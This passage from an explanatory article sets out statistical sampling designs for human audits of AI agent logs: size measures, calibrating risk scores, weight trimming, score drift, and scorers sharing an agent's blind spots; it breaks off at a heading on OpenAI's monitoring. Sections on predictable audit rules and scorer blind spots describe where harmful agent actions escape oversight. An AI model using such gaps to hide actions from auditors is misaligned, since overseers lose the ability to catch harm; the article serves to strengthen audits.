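| The score itself (1, 2, 4, 7) | 322 | 145 | 31 | 3 |
| Each point doubles the harm (1, 2, 8, 64) | 291 | 131 | 55 | 23 |
| Each point multiplies it by 3.16 (1, 3.2, 32, 1,000) | 162 | 116 | 122 | 100 |
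| Each point multiplies it by 10 (1, 10, 1,000, 1,000,000) | 15 | 33 | 352 | 100 |

Every row ranks the actions in the same order, so a validation that only compares rankings could not distinguish the rows, even though their audit results can differ greatly. With the harm rates guessed earlier, using the raw scores as the size measure finds an average of 0.6 harmful actions a week, and the standard error of the estimated impact is about 13,200. Using the illustrative impacts finds an average of 6.6 a week, and the standard error is about 800.

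Weights that experts choose by hand can have the same problem. In *Recursive Governance*, the heaviest weight is only ten times the lightest, which shows how narrow such scales tend to be, although these weights were not meant for sampling. If reads were weighted 0.5, edits 2.5, and messages and production changes 5 each, production changes would again get about three audits.

The zero point matters too. If a company numbers its levels from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the order stays the same, but actions on the lowest level get a size of zero, so staff never inspect them. On *AgentBoundary*'s scale, 3 is the safest score, so an auditor who used the scores directly as sizes would favour harmless actions.

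### Calibrating scores to harm

To calibrate the scores, the auditor has to find out how much harm goes with each level. Past incidents are the most direct evidence. Suppose the company's incidents cost an average of $300 for actions with a score of 2, $3,000 for a score of 4 and $95,000 for a score of 7. The cost then grows by a factor of about 3.2 with each point, so an action with score *s* gets a size of:

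size = 3.2^(s − 1)

This gives roughly the sizes in the table's third row. The person or model scoring the incidents should see only the original log entry, because someone who knows that an edit brought down the website will score it higher than they would have before the outage.

The auditor should average the costs within each level before fitting a curve. The common method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of costs estimates the cost of a typical incident, so it underestimates the average cost at levels with rare disasters. For the ten harmful emails described earlier, averaging the logarithms gives a typical cost of about $1,700, but the true average is $20,900.

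Gaps in incident records bias the curve. Staff hear about expensive failures but may miss cheap ones, so the estimated average cost at low scores is probably too high. The company may have no incidents at the highest scores, and extending the curve to them is a guess. Harmful actions from earlier random audits are fewer but more representative, because the auditor knows each one's chance of being sampled.

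Where incidents are lacking, experts can compare actions directly. The auditor asks how many bad edits would be as serious as one bad production change, rather than asking for a score. People may find a ratio of 1,000 hard to judge, so it helps to ask in steps. If a bad edit is as serious as 5 bad reads, a bad message as serious as 10 bad edits, and a bad production change as serious as 20 bad messages, then a production change is worth 5 × 10 × 20, or 1,000 reads. The auditor can check this by also asking the experts to compare reads with production changes directly. If they answer 200 instead of 1,000, at least one of the steps should be reviewed.

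Experts' ratios can differ widely, so the auditor should combine them with a geometric mean rather than an ordinary average, which the highest answer would dominate. If three engineers answer 200, 1,000 and 5,000, the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 1,000, while the ordinary average is 2,067.

A model can also estimate harm in a unit people can check, such as dollars or hours of repair work. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a model to estimate a different quantity, the time a task would have taken without AI. METR compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones. On average the model was within a factor of two to three of the human estimates, with occasional larger misses. The correlation between the logarithms of the estimates was 0.83, which METR compares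 with 0.67 for human estimates.

Harm is probably harder to estimate than working time, but PPS sampling can tolerate a threefold error fairly well. If the company put the impact of production changes at 333 instead of 1,000, those changes would still get about 56 audits a week, twenty times as many as with the raw scores.

If the company has no incidents to learn from and its experts can't agree on ratios, it can still use the order of the scores. It can make each band of scores a stratum and decide directly how many audits each one gets.

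## Combining the chance of harm with its impact

A size measure based only on potential impact gives a careful production change and a reckless one the same size, because it doesn't account for how likely each is to go wrong. Suppose the auditor has each action's potential impact, *m*, and the probability that it is harmful, *p*. The best way to combine them depends on whether the company wants to catch harm or estimate how much there is.

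### Catching the most harm

Auditing an action uncovers harm of *m* with probability *p*, so the average harm uncovered is p × m, the action's expected harm. To catch as much harm as possible, the staff inspect the 500 actions with the largest p × m. A random draw in proportion to p × m would catch less, because some audits would go to lower-ranked actions.

With the harm rates guessed earlier, the expected harm is 0.0001 for a read, 0.005 for a file edit, 0.5 for an outbound message and 50 for a production change. The staff would inspect 400 messages and all 100 production changes, and find on average 5,200 of the week's 6,048 units of harm.

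Finding harm is more useful when someone can still do something about it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compares ways of ranking possibly wrong answers for review when reviewers can check only 20% of them. One ranking used the estimated risk that an answer was wrong. The other multiplied that risk by the error's estimated impact and by how much a reviewer could do about it. On public data with injected errors, the two rankings left almost the same exposure to wrong answers (0.605 and 0.600, against 0.800 for random review). On the paper's other score, PRRE, where lower is also better, ranking by risk scored 0.881, close to random review's 0.911, while the combined ranking scored 0.716.

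For an agent log, the extra factor is the share of the damage that people can still prevent or repair at the time of the audit. Suppose two actions are equally likely to be harmful. The first could do damage of 1,000, of which 10% is still preventable, and the second could do damage of 300, of which 50% is still preventable. Auditors should check the second action first, because doing so could prevent damage of 150 instead of 100.

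*CASEL* (2026) offers some support for weighting risk by consequences in agents that use tools. In its simulation, choosing which steps to scrutinize by consequence-weighted risk and reversibility roughly halved severe side effects, compared with choosing the most uncertain steps. But the scrutiny took place while the agents worked, and the result depends on the simulation's assumptions about the burden and effectiveness of intervening.

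### The best sizes for estimating total harm

To estimate the total, the auditor wants the design with the smallest variance. Under Poisson sampling, the variance is the sum of y² × (1 − π)/π over all actions. The auditor doesn't know *y* in advance, but can average over its possible values. If a harmful action does its full potential damage, *y* is *m* with probability *p* and zero otherwise, so the average of y² is m²p. This gives:

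expected variance = sum of m²p/π − sum of m²p

The second sum is the same for every design, so the auditor only has to minimise the first while keeping the sum of the inclusion probabilities equal to the number of audits.

Now move a tiny amount of inclusion probability, δ, from one action to another. The term of the action that gains falls by about δ × m²p/π², using that action's own numbers, and the term of the action that loses rises by the same expression with its numbers. If m²p/π² differs between the two actions, moving probability towards the larger value lowers the variance. The best design is therefore the one in which m²p/π² is equal for all actions, which means:

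π is proportional to m × √p

A proportional increase in impact raises an action's size more than the same increase in the chance of harm, because the variance depends on squared harm. Making the impact ten times as large multiplies m²p by 100, while making harm ten times as likely multiplies it by 10. The size is the square root of m²p, so it grows by a factor of 10 in the first case and about 3.2 in the second.

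When the rule gives an action a selection probability above 1, the auditor always selects it, as in ordinary PPS sampling. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, prove a similar result for choosing which AI outputs an expensive rater should check. Under the best policy, the rater checks outputs with probability proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, up to a threshold, and checks every output above that threshold.

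Survey statisticians have a more general version. *Toward design-based inference for data integration* (2026) credits Isaki and Fuller (1982) with showing that inclusion probabilities should be proportional to the standard deviation of the quantity measured, given what the designer already knows about each item. For harm, that standard deviation is m√(p(1 − p)), which is approximately m√p when *p* is small. The rule therefore amounts to Neyman allocation with every action as its own group. If the company only wants to count harmful actions, *m* is 1 for every action and the best size measure is √p.

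*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) uses an estimator that starts with a prediction for every item and corrects it using the sampled items. The best size measure for this estimator is the square root of the expected squared prediction error. Suppose an action has probability p of being harmful and impact m if it is. If the auditor predicts no harm for any action, the best size is m√p. If the auditor predicts p × m for each action, it is m√(p(1 − p)). The difference matters when harm is likely. For an action with a 90% chance of being harmful, the first size is 0.95 × m and the second is 0.3 × m. Auditing that action is very likely to catch harm, but it improves the second estimate less because the prediction already includes most of the action's harm.

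Harmful actions of the same kind can also do very different amounts of damage. In that case, *m* should be the average damage for catching harm, but the root mean square (the square root of the average squared damage) for estimation. The ten harmful emails described earlier cost $20,900 on average, but their root mean square is about $63,300 because one of them cost $200,000. An auditor who uses the average gives such emails about a third of the size they need for estimation.

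### Two actions in three different orders

In this example, action X has an impact of 1,000 and a 0.0001 chance of being harmful, while action Y has an impact of 10 and a 0.04 chance. Their expected harms are 0.1 and 0.4, so Y ranks first by a ratio of 4 to 1. For estimation, the size is the impact times the square root of the chance of harm. This gives 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 for X and 10 × 0.2 = 2 for Y, so X ranks first by 5 to 1. By impact alone, X ranks first by 100 to 1.

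The table shows what happens if the two actions share a total inclusion probability of 0.6.

| How the auditor divides it | Chance for X | Chance for Y | Harm uncovered, on average | Expected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the larger p × m | 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 | No unbiased estimate |
| In proportion to p × m | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 738 |
| Equally | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 243 |
| In proportion to m√p | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 136 |
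| In proportion to *m* | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.06 | 738 |

Sampling by expected harm and sampling by impact alone give the same variance whenever no selection probability π reaches 1, even though they favour opposite actions. Let M be the sum of all impacts and H the sum of all expected harms. If the auditor samples by impact, π is n × m/M, and the sum of m²p/π is M × H/n. If the auditor samples by expected harm, π is n × p × m/H, and the sum is again M × H/n. Sampling by impact leaves out the probability of harm, while sampling by expected harm gives it too much weight. The best size measure, m√p, is the geometric mean of m and pm.

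Both of these rules do worse here than giving X and Y equal chances. They do better than equal chances only if actions with a larger impact also tend to have a larger expected harm, but between X and Y, the action with the larger impact has the smaller expected harm.

In the example log, production changes have both the largest impact and the highest guessed harm rate, so all three size measures do far better than the blind draw. The standard errors below assume Poisson sampling.

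| Size measure | Reads | Edits | Messages | Production changes | Harm uncovered, of 6,048 | Standard error, impact | Standard error, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* | 121 | 136 | 143 | 100 | 5,072 | 804 | 89 |
| m√p | 24 | 87 | 289 | 100 | 5,145 | 620 | 174 |
| p × m | 3 | 34 | 363 | 100 | 5,181 | 804 | 468 |

The amount of harm uncovered hardly differs between designs, because they all include every production change. With m√p, the staff uncover 99% as much harm as with the best possible ranking, and the impact estimate has the smallest error. It is therefore a good choice for a company that wants to uncover harm and estimate its impact but doesn't need an accurate count. Sampling by expected harm is especially bad for counting, because a read has only about a 1 in 26,000 chance of inspection, so each harmful read found would add about 26,000 to the estimated number.

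### Audits that take different amounts of time

Suppose the limit is the staff's time instead of the number of audits, and an audit of an action takes *c* minutes. The auditor should then compare what each minute achieves. For catching harm, the staff rank actions by p × m/c. For estimation, the argument about moving inclusion probability now applies to minutes, so m²p/(c × π²) has to be equal for all actions. The best inclusion probability is therefore proportional to:

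m × √(p/c)

If auditing X takes 40 minutes and auditing Y takes 10, X's lead over Y for estimation shrinks from 5:1 to 2.5:1. For catching harm, Y's lead over X grows from 4:1 to 16:1.

Accounting for audit time can even eliminate certainty selections. Suppose the staff in the example have 5,000 minutes a week, and an audit takes 40 minutes for a production change and 10 minutes for any other action. The formula then gives each production change a 97% chance of inspection. Those audits use 77% of the time and leave enough for about 114 others: 82 messages, 25 edits and 7 reads.

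### The same conflict in tax audits

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* measured this conflict on real IRS data. It simulated audits of 600 tax returns a year, chosen from more than 10,000, for the years 2006 to 2014. A model predicted how much unpaid tax auditing each return would reveal, the tax equivalent of expected harm.

| Selection | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the population estimate | Spread of the estimate |
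|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Largest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Weighted random draw, strongest tilt | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Weighted random draw, milder tilt | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |

When the researchers always chose the returns with the largest predictions, they had to use the model to estimate the population figure. The estimate was biased, but its small spread made it look reliable. For the weighted draws, they grouped returns by a transformed version of the prediction, sampled the higher groups more often, and corrected for this with weights. With these draws, they found more than three times as much money as with random selection, and the estimates had almost no bias but varied much more. The researchers had tuned the draws mainly to collect tax, and a design tuned for precision would have sampled returns with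 small predictions more often.

### Pinterest's mix of views and risk scores

For Pinterest's daily estimate of rule-breaking views, Dobi and colleagues combine something like *m* with something like *p*. For each piece of content, they have the number of views that day and a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The sampling weight is:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and the score affect selection, and the small constant ε ensures that content with a tiny score can still be selected. Content without a score gets a substitute score, such as the day's median. In production both exponents are 1, so the weight is essentially views times score. If the score were a true probability of harm, this weight would be the expected harm, with views as the impact.

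The researchers tested the formula on an artificial population of 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the rule. A few items had very many views, and the risk score was useful but imperfect. For each setting, they drew 500 samples of 10,000 items. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the 95% interval about 46% narrower. Getting the same precision with γ = 0 would take about 3.4 times as many labels. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%.

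With γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ = 1. It was also over 50% wider than with no risk score, even though the sample contained forty times as many violations. The effective sample size fell to about 1% of the number of labels. The simulation also estimated the total number of views from the sample, and a few low-score items with very large weights made that estimate unstable. An auditor who takes the total from the log avoids this error.

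Over a year of daily production runs, Dobi and colleagues compared sampling by views times score with sampling by views alone. With the same number of labels, including the score multiplied the violating share of the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. They don't report how much narrower the intervals became in those areas, and it can't be calculated from these increases alone.

For rare violations, the score can reduce the variance by at most a factor equal to the lift, and does so only if it raises every violation's chance of selection by the same factor. Suppose the score makes nine-tenths of the violating views 12 times as likely to enter the sample, and the remaining tenth only a fifth as likely. The average lift is 10.8, but the variance falls by only 42% and the interval narrows by 24%, because the violations with low scores have large weights.

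Multiplying views by a calibrated score might not improve the estimate. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, 2% of the content with a score of 0.02 breaks the rule. Views times score would then equal expected harm exactly, but sampling by it would have the same variance as sampling by views alone, even if it found many more violations. The best weight would be views times the square root of the score, or γ = 0.5.

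An exponent of 1 to 2 worked best in the simulation because the score was far from calibrated. The simulation's settings imply that an item with a score of 0.2 had a 0.001% chance of breaking the rule, one with 0.5 had a 0.5% chance, and one with 0.8 had a 72% chance. The true probability rose so steeply that even its square root rose faster than the score. The result is therefore consistent with the square-root rule, but it doesn't show which exponent would suit another company's score.

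Facebook's *ml_sampler* (archived in 2021), an open-source tool for the same task, also separates the two goals. In its demonstration, sampling in proportion to the score found the most positive items, but spreading the sample roughly evenly over the range of scores gave the best balance of precision across good and bad models.

The lifts also depend on who decides whether an item breaks the rule. At Pinterest a language model makes most of these decisions, and experts who review its false positives typically find borderline content. Such content probably has high risk scores too, so sampling by score would select more of it, and some of the measured lift could come from wrong labels. A human audit of an agent log would avoid the language model's errors but cover far fewer items. Pinterest typically labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day, while the staff in the example inspect 500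 actions a week.

### What carries over to agent logs

An auditor can use the same sampling method with a size measure that multiplies impact by a function of a risk score, drawing the sample as the log arrives and storing the information needed to compute the weights. A small constant like ε is useful for actions with low risk scores, and unscored actions need a substitute score so that they can still be sampled.

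The two cases differ most in how they measure impact. Pinterest's software counts views, which are also the unit of the final result, so an item with 5,000 views contributes exactly 5,000 if it breaks the rule. For most agent actions, the auditor can only judge the potential impact, and the damage staff later find may be quite different.

An error in the impact also changes an action's size for estimation more than a proportional error in the chance of harm. Overestimating the chance of harm by a factor of four only doubles the size, while overestimating the impact by the same factor makes the size four times too large. An auditor with little time should therefore work on the impact values first and can use a rough probability, such as one harm rate for each band of risk scores.

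Pinterest's way of choosing the exponents is harder to copy. Dobi and colleagues advise running γ = 0 and γ = 1 side by side for a few days and comparing the number of violations, the effective sample size and the interval width. They then raise γ only as far as needed to find enough violations. In the example log, a week of PPS sampling by impact finds fewer than two harmful actions outside production, so a few days of testing would show almost nothing. The auditor would have to start from the square-root rule and a rough calibration.

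No published study seems to compare size measures on real agent logs, so the case for m√p rests on the derivation and on evidence from other fields. Two studies come fairly close. For *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), experts reviewed 300 recorded runs of coding agents: all 117 that a rule had rated high-risk, all 12 low-risk ones, and 171 medium-risk ones. They agreed with the rule's risk level in 92.7% of cases. But the researchers favoured medium-risk runs with signs of loss or with actions that changed something, instead of drawing them with known probabilities, so the sample can't be used to estimate how another size measure would have performed. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that chooses new test runs for situations that an agent often meets but its logs rarely cover. The method greatly improved estimates of the agent's performance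 in simulated environments, but it doesn't select existing log entries for people to inspect.

A company could make the comparison with audits it has already done. For each harmful action in an earlier probability sample, the auditor knows the damage *y* and the old inclusion probability, and can calculate the probability that a different size measure would have given it. The variance under the new design is then approximately:

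estimated variance = sum over the sampled actions of y² × (1/π_new − 1)/π_old

In the example log, a year of PPS sampling by impact would find about 340 harmful actions. About 260 of them would be production changes, which all three size measures select with certainty, so a comparison of the measures would depend on about 75 messages, 7 edits and probably no more than one read.

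## What happens when the size measure is wrong

Any size measure will be wrong for some actions. The damage depends on whether the wrong size is zero, too small or too large. The table shows one harmful message from the example log, with an impact of 50, at different sizes. Everything else stays the same, including PPS sampling with the usual interval of 662.5 outside production.

| Size the message gets | Chance of inspection | What it adds to the impact estimate if found |
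|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nothing, because nobody can find it |
| 1 | 0.0015 | 33,125 |
| 50 (correct) | 0.0755 | 662.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50 |

An action with a size of zero can't enter the sample, so the estimate is biased. It is 50 too low every week, and pooling years of audits doesn't correct it. The confidence interval doesn't show the bias either, because it reflects only the actions that could have been sampled. Ordinary software can assign a size of zero by rounding down a score of 0.3 or by skipping a tool that someone once marked as safe.

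A size that is far too small leaves the estimate unbiased but makes it unstable. With a size of 1, this message alone contributes a standard error of about 1,290, compared with 800 for the whole log under the harm rates guessed earlier.

Giving one action far too large a size wastes at most one audit, but making the same error on many actions can waste many audits. If software misclassifies 100 harmless reads as production changes, the staff inspect all 100 and have 300 audits left for everything else instead of 400. Every other action outside production is then a quarter less likely to be inspected, and the standard error for impact rises from about 800 to 940.

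When an auditor is unsure of an action's size, rounding up is safer than rounding down. Raising every size in the log by the same factor has no effect, because only the ratios between sizes matter.

### Basu's elephants

*The Circus Example* (Basu, 1971) contains the best-known warning about bad size measures. In the story, a circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but would rather weigh only one. Three years earlier, an elephant called Sambo had the average weight of the herd, and the trainer believes he still does. The owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50.

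The circus statistician objects that this isn't a random sample. They compromise on a draw that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900. The draw selects Sambo, and the owner is ready to multiply Sambo's weight by 50. But the statistician insists on the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides Sambo's weight by 99/100, so the estimate for the whole herd is about the weight of one elephant. If the draw had selected Jumbo, the largest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

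If every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, the true total is 200 tonnes. The estimate is 4.04 tonnes with probability 0.99 and 19,600 tonnes with probability 0.01, so it averages 200. But *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) points out that the estimate is far from the truth in every possible sample. Basu objected that being right on average over imaginary repetitions doesn't help someone who has one sample and can see that the answer is absurd. Rao's *Interplay Between Sample Survey Theory and Practice* reports that the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley concluded that the example destroys the theory of estimating from selection probabilities.

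Hájek replied by changing the estimator so that it divides by the sum of the sampling weights. With a sample of one, the sampling weight cancels, and the estimated average is the weight of the sampled elephant. Multiplying by 50 gives the owner's own answer if Sambo is sampled and a somewhat high one if Jumbo is. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) describes Hájek's more general version, which also uses what the owner already knows. If the herd weighed 200 tonnes three years ago and Jumbo has grown from 6 tonnes to 6.3, the estimate is 200 × 6.3/6, or 210 tonnes.

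Rao blames the sampling design. The selection probabilities were unrelated to the elephants' weights, although the owner had a list of old weights that would have made an excellent size measure. Rao considers Lindley's verdict unfair because the theorists who recommended the estimator had stated which designs it suits. In 1966, Rao had proposed estimators for surveys that measure many quantities. These estimators ignore the sampling weights when a quantity has little to do with size, such as the number of poultry on farms sampled with probability proportional to area.

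These replies are less useful to an auditor of agent logs than to the circus owner, because the owner has old weights for every elephant and the auditor has no earlier measurement of the harm in this week's actions. Hájek's estimator also helps less with rarer quantities. In simulations by Datta and Polson, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator had about 4.3 times the squared error of Hájek's when success rates ranged from 60% to 90%, but only 1.6 times when they ranged from 10% to 40%. Harm at a rate of 0.02% is much rarer, so Hájek's estimator would probably help even less.

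The same simulations included a Bayesian estimator that ignores the weights and relies almost entirely on the raw share of successes in the sample. It had the smallest error when success was unrelated to the chance of selection, but it was biased when the two were correlated. An auditor who samples by risk or impact creates that correlation on purpose. With the guessed harm rates, PPS sampling finds 6.6 harmful actions in 500 audits, a raw share of 1.3%, while the true share in the log is 0.05%.

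### Harmful actions hidden among reads

Suppose the 20 harmful actions in the example log are all reads. Equal-probability sampling still finds at least one of them in about 9.5% of weeks. PPS sampling by impact gives each read only a 1/662.5 chance of being sampled, so it finds at least one in about 3% of weeks. The average wait to find the first one grows from about 10 weeks to 34.

The standard error of the estimated count also rises, from about 63 to 115. In 97% of weeks the staff report zero harmful actions. In the other weeks, each harmful action they find counts as about 662, so they report at least 33 times the true number.

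PPS sampling is less likely than the blind draw to select any action with a size below about 3.3, because at that size its selection probability is 3.3/662.5, or about 0.005, the same as the blind draw's. In this log, all the reads fall below that size, and no other actions do. If the 20 harmful actions were outbound messages instead, PPS sampling would find at least one in 79% of weeks.

The loss matters only if the sizes are wrong. If each bad read does one unit of damage, the 20 reads together do less than half the damage of one bad message, and the auditor was right to focus on other actions. If each one exposes a customer database and does 1,000 units of damage, together they do 20,000 units, over three times the harm implied by the earlier guesses. The standard error of the impact estimate is then about 115,000.

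### Minimum sizes and a random share

An auditor can limit the damage from a wrong size measure by giving every action a *minimum size*. In the example log, a minimum of 2 doubles the size of each read but raises each read's chance of inspection by only 54%, because the sampling interval also grows, from 662.5 to 862.5.

Another protection is to keep part of the budget random, as suggested earlier. If this *random share* is 100 audits, the staff draw them with equal probability from the 99,900 actions outside production and select the other 400 by size. After the 100 production changes, that leaves 300 audits to spread by size. A read can enter the sample through either draw, so its inclusion probability is:

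1 − (1 − 100/99,900) × (1 − 300/265,000) ≈ 0.0021

The auditor has to use this combined probability for the weight, whichever draw selected the read.

The table compares these protections when the log contains the 20 harmful reads. The last column instead uses the harm rates guessed earlier, with harm in every kind of action.

| Design | Chance of finding one | Chance if the 20 reads score zero | Weight of an ordinary read | Standard error, number | Standard error, impact |
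|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind draw | 9.5% | 9.5% | 200 | 63 | 31,700 |
| PPS | 3.0% | 0% | 662 | 115 | 800 |
| PPS, minimum size 2 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 431 | 93 | 920 |
| PPS, 100 random audits | 4.2% | 2.0% | 469 | 97 | 920 |

Neither protection does much to catch the hidden reads. The random share raises the chance of finding one only from 3.0% to 4.2%, and it makes impact estimates about 15% less precise. It is more useful for guarding against gross errors. An action that the scorer rates at zero still has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, so no weight can exceed about 1,000, and the estimate stays unbiased.

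The minimum size does slightly better in the table, but it works only if the software applies it to every action. A bug that drops unscored actions before the draw would defeat it. The random share needs only the list of log entries, so it still works when the scoring software fails.

The auditor can also choose the largest acceptable weight first and then work out how many audits it requires. To keep every weight at or below 500, each action needs an inclusion probability of at least 0.002, which takes at least 160 audits for the 80,000 reads. A cap below 200 is impossible with 500 audits, because the blind draw spreads them evenly and still gives every action a weight of 200. A minimum inclusion probability is worth these audits because it bounds the variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, as Datta and Polson show. The bound grows without limit as the minimum approaches zero.

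### Trimming extreme weights

If the sample already contains an action with a very large weight, the auditor can reduce that weight before calculating the estimate. This is called *weight trimming*. It requires no extra audits, but it biases the estimate.

Zong, Zhu and Zou (2018), in *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling*, choose a threshold and replace every smaller inclusion probability with it. An action with true probability π and threshold *t* then contributes π/t of its value on average instead of all of it, so:

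bias = sum over the actions below the threshold of (π/t − 1) × y

In their first example, a population of 3,000 has three equal groups with inclusion probabilities of 0.2, 0.08 and 0.001. They trim the largest weight from 1,000 to 12.5 by replacing 0.001 with 0.08 in the weight calculation. The mean squared error (the variance plus the squared bias) falls by 37%, and the variance falls from 0.119 to 0.003. But the trimmed estimate gives almost no weight to the third group, so it averages about a third below the true mean.

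They intended that threshold only as an illustration. Their actual rule is more conservative. It sorts the probabilities from small to large and raises the *K* smallest to the value of the *K*th, as long as the *K*th is no larger than 1/(K + 1). The rule would change nothing in the example log, because all 80,000 reads share the lowest probability. It would raise some probabilities if a few hundred actions had much smaller ones than the reads.

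*Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* (2018) instead chooses the threshold that minimises an estimate of the mean squared error, and warns that bias dominates with heavier trimming. But mean squared error is a poor criterion when harm is rare. If the log contains 20 harmful reads, an auditor who always reported zero without checking any reads would be off by 20, which is less than the standard error of either the blind draw or PPS sampling.

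Trimming also becomes less attractive as audits accumulate. If the auditor trims the reads' weight from 662 to 200, the typical error of the weekly count falls from 115 to about 37, but the estimate averages 6 harmful actions instead of 20. Pooling the weekly estimates reduces the random error but not the bias, so after about 62 weeks the untrimmed estimate is more accurate. A company that wants a long-run figure should keep the original weights. If it publishes a trimmed weekly figure, it should show the untrimmed one next to it.

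### When the auditee can predict the selection

The harmful actions so far were hidden by accident, but someone who knows how the auditor selects items can also hide them on purpose, where the auditor rarely looks. Economists study this problem with *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break a rule.

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes the simplest version. The other side prefers to violate if the inspector never inspects. Constant inspection makes the other side comply, but then the inspector is tempted to save the effort. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random, so some violations always remain.

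von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses an inspector who has to spread a few inspections over many periods while the other side watches. With one inspection, ten periods and a penalty as large as the gain from a violation, his formula gives a 1 in 11 chance of inspection in each of the first nine periods and 2 in 11 in the last. The inspector holds back slightly because everyone knows that the rest of the time is safe once the inspection has happened. An auditor can avoid this weakness by drawing the sample after the week is over.

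Auditors have to keep the outcome of the draw secret, but secrecy about the rule matters less. Von Stengel shows that an inspector who can commit to the random schedule in advance does better than one who can't, because the other side then acts legally as long as inspections remain. But a published schedule deters violations only if the chance of inspection is high enough everywhere. If it is too low somewhere, people can use the schedule to find where they are less likely to be caught.

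PPS sampling has no such weakness for money. Suppose a clerk in the earlier invoice audit, which had an interval of $10,000, considers adding a fake invoice. The chance of selection grows with the amount, so if a clerk who is caught loses the money and a job worth $10,000 or more, no fake invoice is worth the risk on average. If every invoice had a 5% chance of selection instead, a clerk with a $10,000 job would profit on average from any fake invoice above about $530.

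This protection depends on the recorded amount matching what the clerk gains. A clerk who can record a $10,000 gain as $100 faces a 1% chance of selection and has an expected gain of about $9,800. The clerk therefore has a reason to understate invoices deliberately, whereas the invoice in the earlier example was understated by accident. A size measure deters best if the people under audit can't influence it.

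Database auditors have to deal with employees who look up records without a legitimate reason. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) credits Blocki and colleagues with first treating this kind of audit as a game between auditor and auditee. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) uses a game to decide which alerts auditors with a limited budget should check first, and its method outperformed natural alternatives in experiments. According to the paper, it is unclear how much the result depends on the chosen parameters. The paper also assumes that the violator gains exactly what the auditor loses, which is doubtful for a nosy employee.

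Financial auditing standards take a similar approach. ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, requires auditors to build some unpredictability into what they test and when. It suggests, for example, testing balances that auditors would otherwise skip as too small or too low in risk. Spending part of the audit budget on random selection does this automatically. This matters for AI agents too, because a part of the log that predictably gets low scores is a weakness.

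### Scores that drift

A size measure can become wrong within months as agents get new tools or someone updates the scoring model. Dobi and colleagues argue that such drift mostly widens the confidence intervals of Pinterest's estimates instead of biasing them, because the weights correct for whatever sampling probabilities the scores produced. This follows from the mathematics, but they report no measurements of it. When Pinterest replaces a scoring model, it runs the old and new scores side by side and checks that the estimates agree within their statistical uncertainty.

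The argument holds only if the auditor stores each selection probability at the time of the draw. A message sampled with a size of 50 has a weight of 13.25. If someone later recalculates that weight using a new scorer that gives the message a size of 5, the message counts about ten times too much.

In a small audit of rare harm, the calculated interval may also fail to widen. Suppose 40 of the 100 weekly production changes move to a new deployment tool, which the scorer doesn't recognise and rates like a read. Two of the five harmful changes are among them. The staff now have about a 0.3% chance of finding either one, so in nearly every week they find three harmful production changes instead of five. The true standard error for impact rises from about 800 to almost 35,000, but the auditor calculates it from the harmful actions in the sample. Because those two are usually missing, the calculation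 doesn't show the increase, and the agents appear safer than before.

The warning sign is that the number of certainty selections has dropped from 100 to 60 while the agents are doing the same work. Dobi and colleagues monitor the distribution of scores and the mix of content to catch changes like this. An agent auditor could compare the average size for each tool from week to week and check any new tool by hand.

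When the estimate suddenly jumps, the auditor should first check the action with the largest weight. Pinterest keeps the sampled items so that staff can see whether a change is real or comes from a few items with large weights. Such items are most likely to cause a change when violations are very rare.

### Scorers that share the agent's blind spots

A scorer built on the same model as the agent may misjudge an action for the same reason the agent did. If the agent deletes a folder because it mistakes the contents for temporary files, a similar model reading the log may make the same mistake and give the deletion a small size.

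Errors from blind spots that a scorer shares with the agent are much worse than random ones. For example, two scorers might each wrongly give 190 of the 1,900 outbound messages a size of 1. One makes its mistakes at random, so they include about two of the 19 messages that are harmful under the earlier guesses. The other shares the agent's blind spots, and its mistakes include ten of the 19. Both score 90% of the messages correctly, so a test of overall accuracy rates them equally. But the standard error for impact is about 1,900 with the random mistakes and 4,000 with the shared ones, compared with roughly 800 if the sizes are correct. The auditor can tell the scorers apart only by checking the scores of actions known to be harmful, including some found by a random draw.

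Who judges the sampled items also matters. At Pinterest, the language model that labels content is independent of the models that supply the risk scores, so the measurement depends less on those models. In an agent audit, people make the final judgement, but they can correct a blind spot in the risk scores only when the sample includes an action the scores missed. With 100 random audits a week and 20 hidden harmful reads, the random share of the sample would include one only about once a year.

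A protection that takes less work is to calculate a second size without a model, by applying fixed rules to facts such as the tool, the account's permissions and the number of records changed, and then use the larger of the two sizes. The deletion then gets a small size only if both methods underrate it. This wastes some audits on harmless actions that either method overrates, at most one for each action.

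## Machine screening followed by human audits

Even when a model reads every action in the log and flags whatever seems harmful, auditors still need to sample, and may still need to choose a size measure. If people check only the flagged actions, they can find the model's false alarms but not the harmful actions it missed.

### Monitoring at OpenAI

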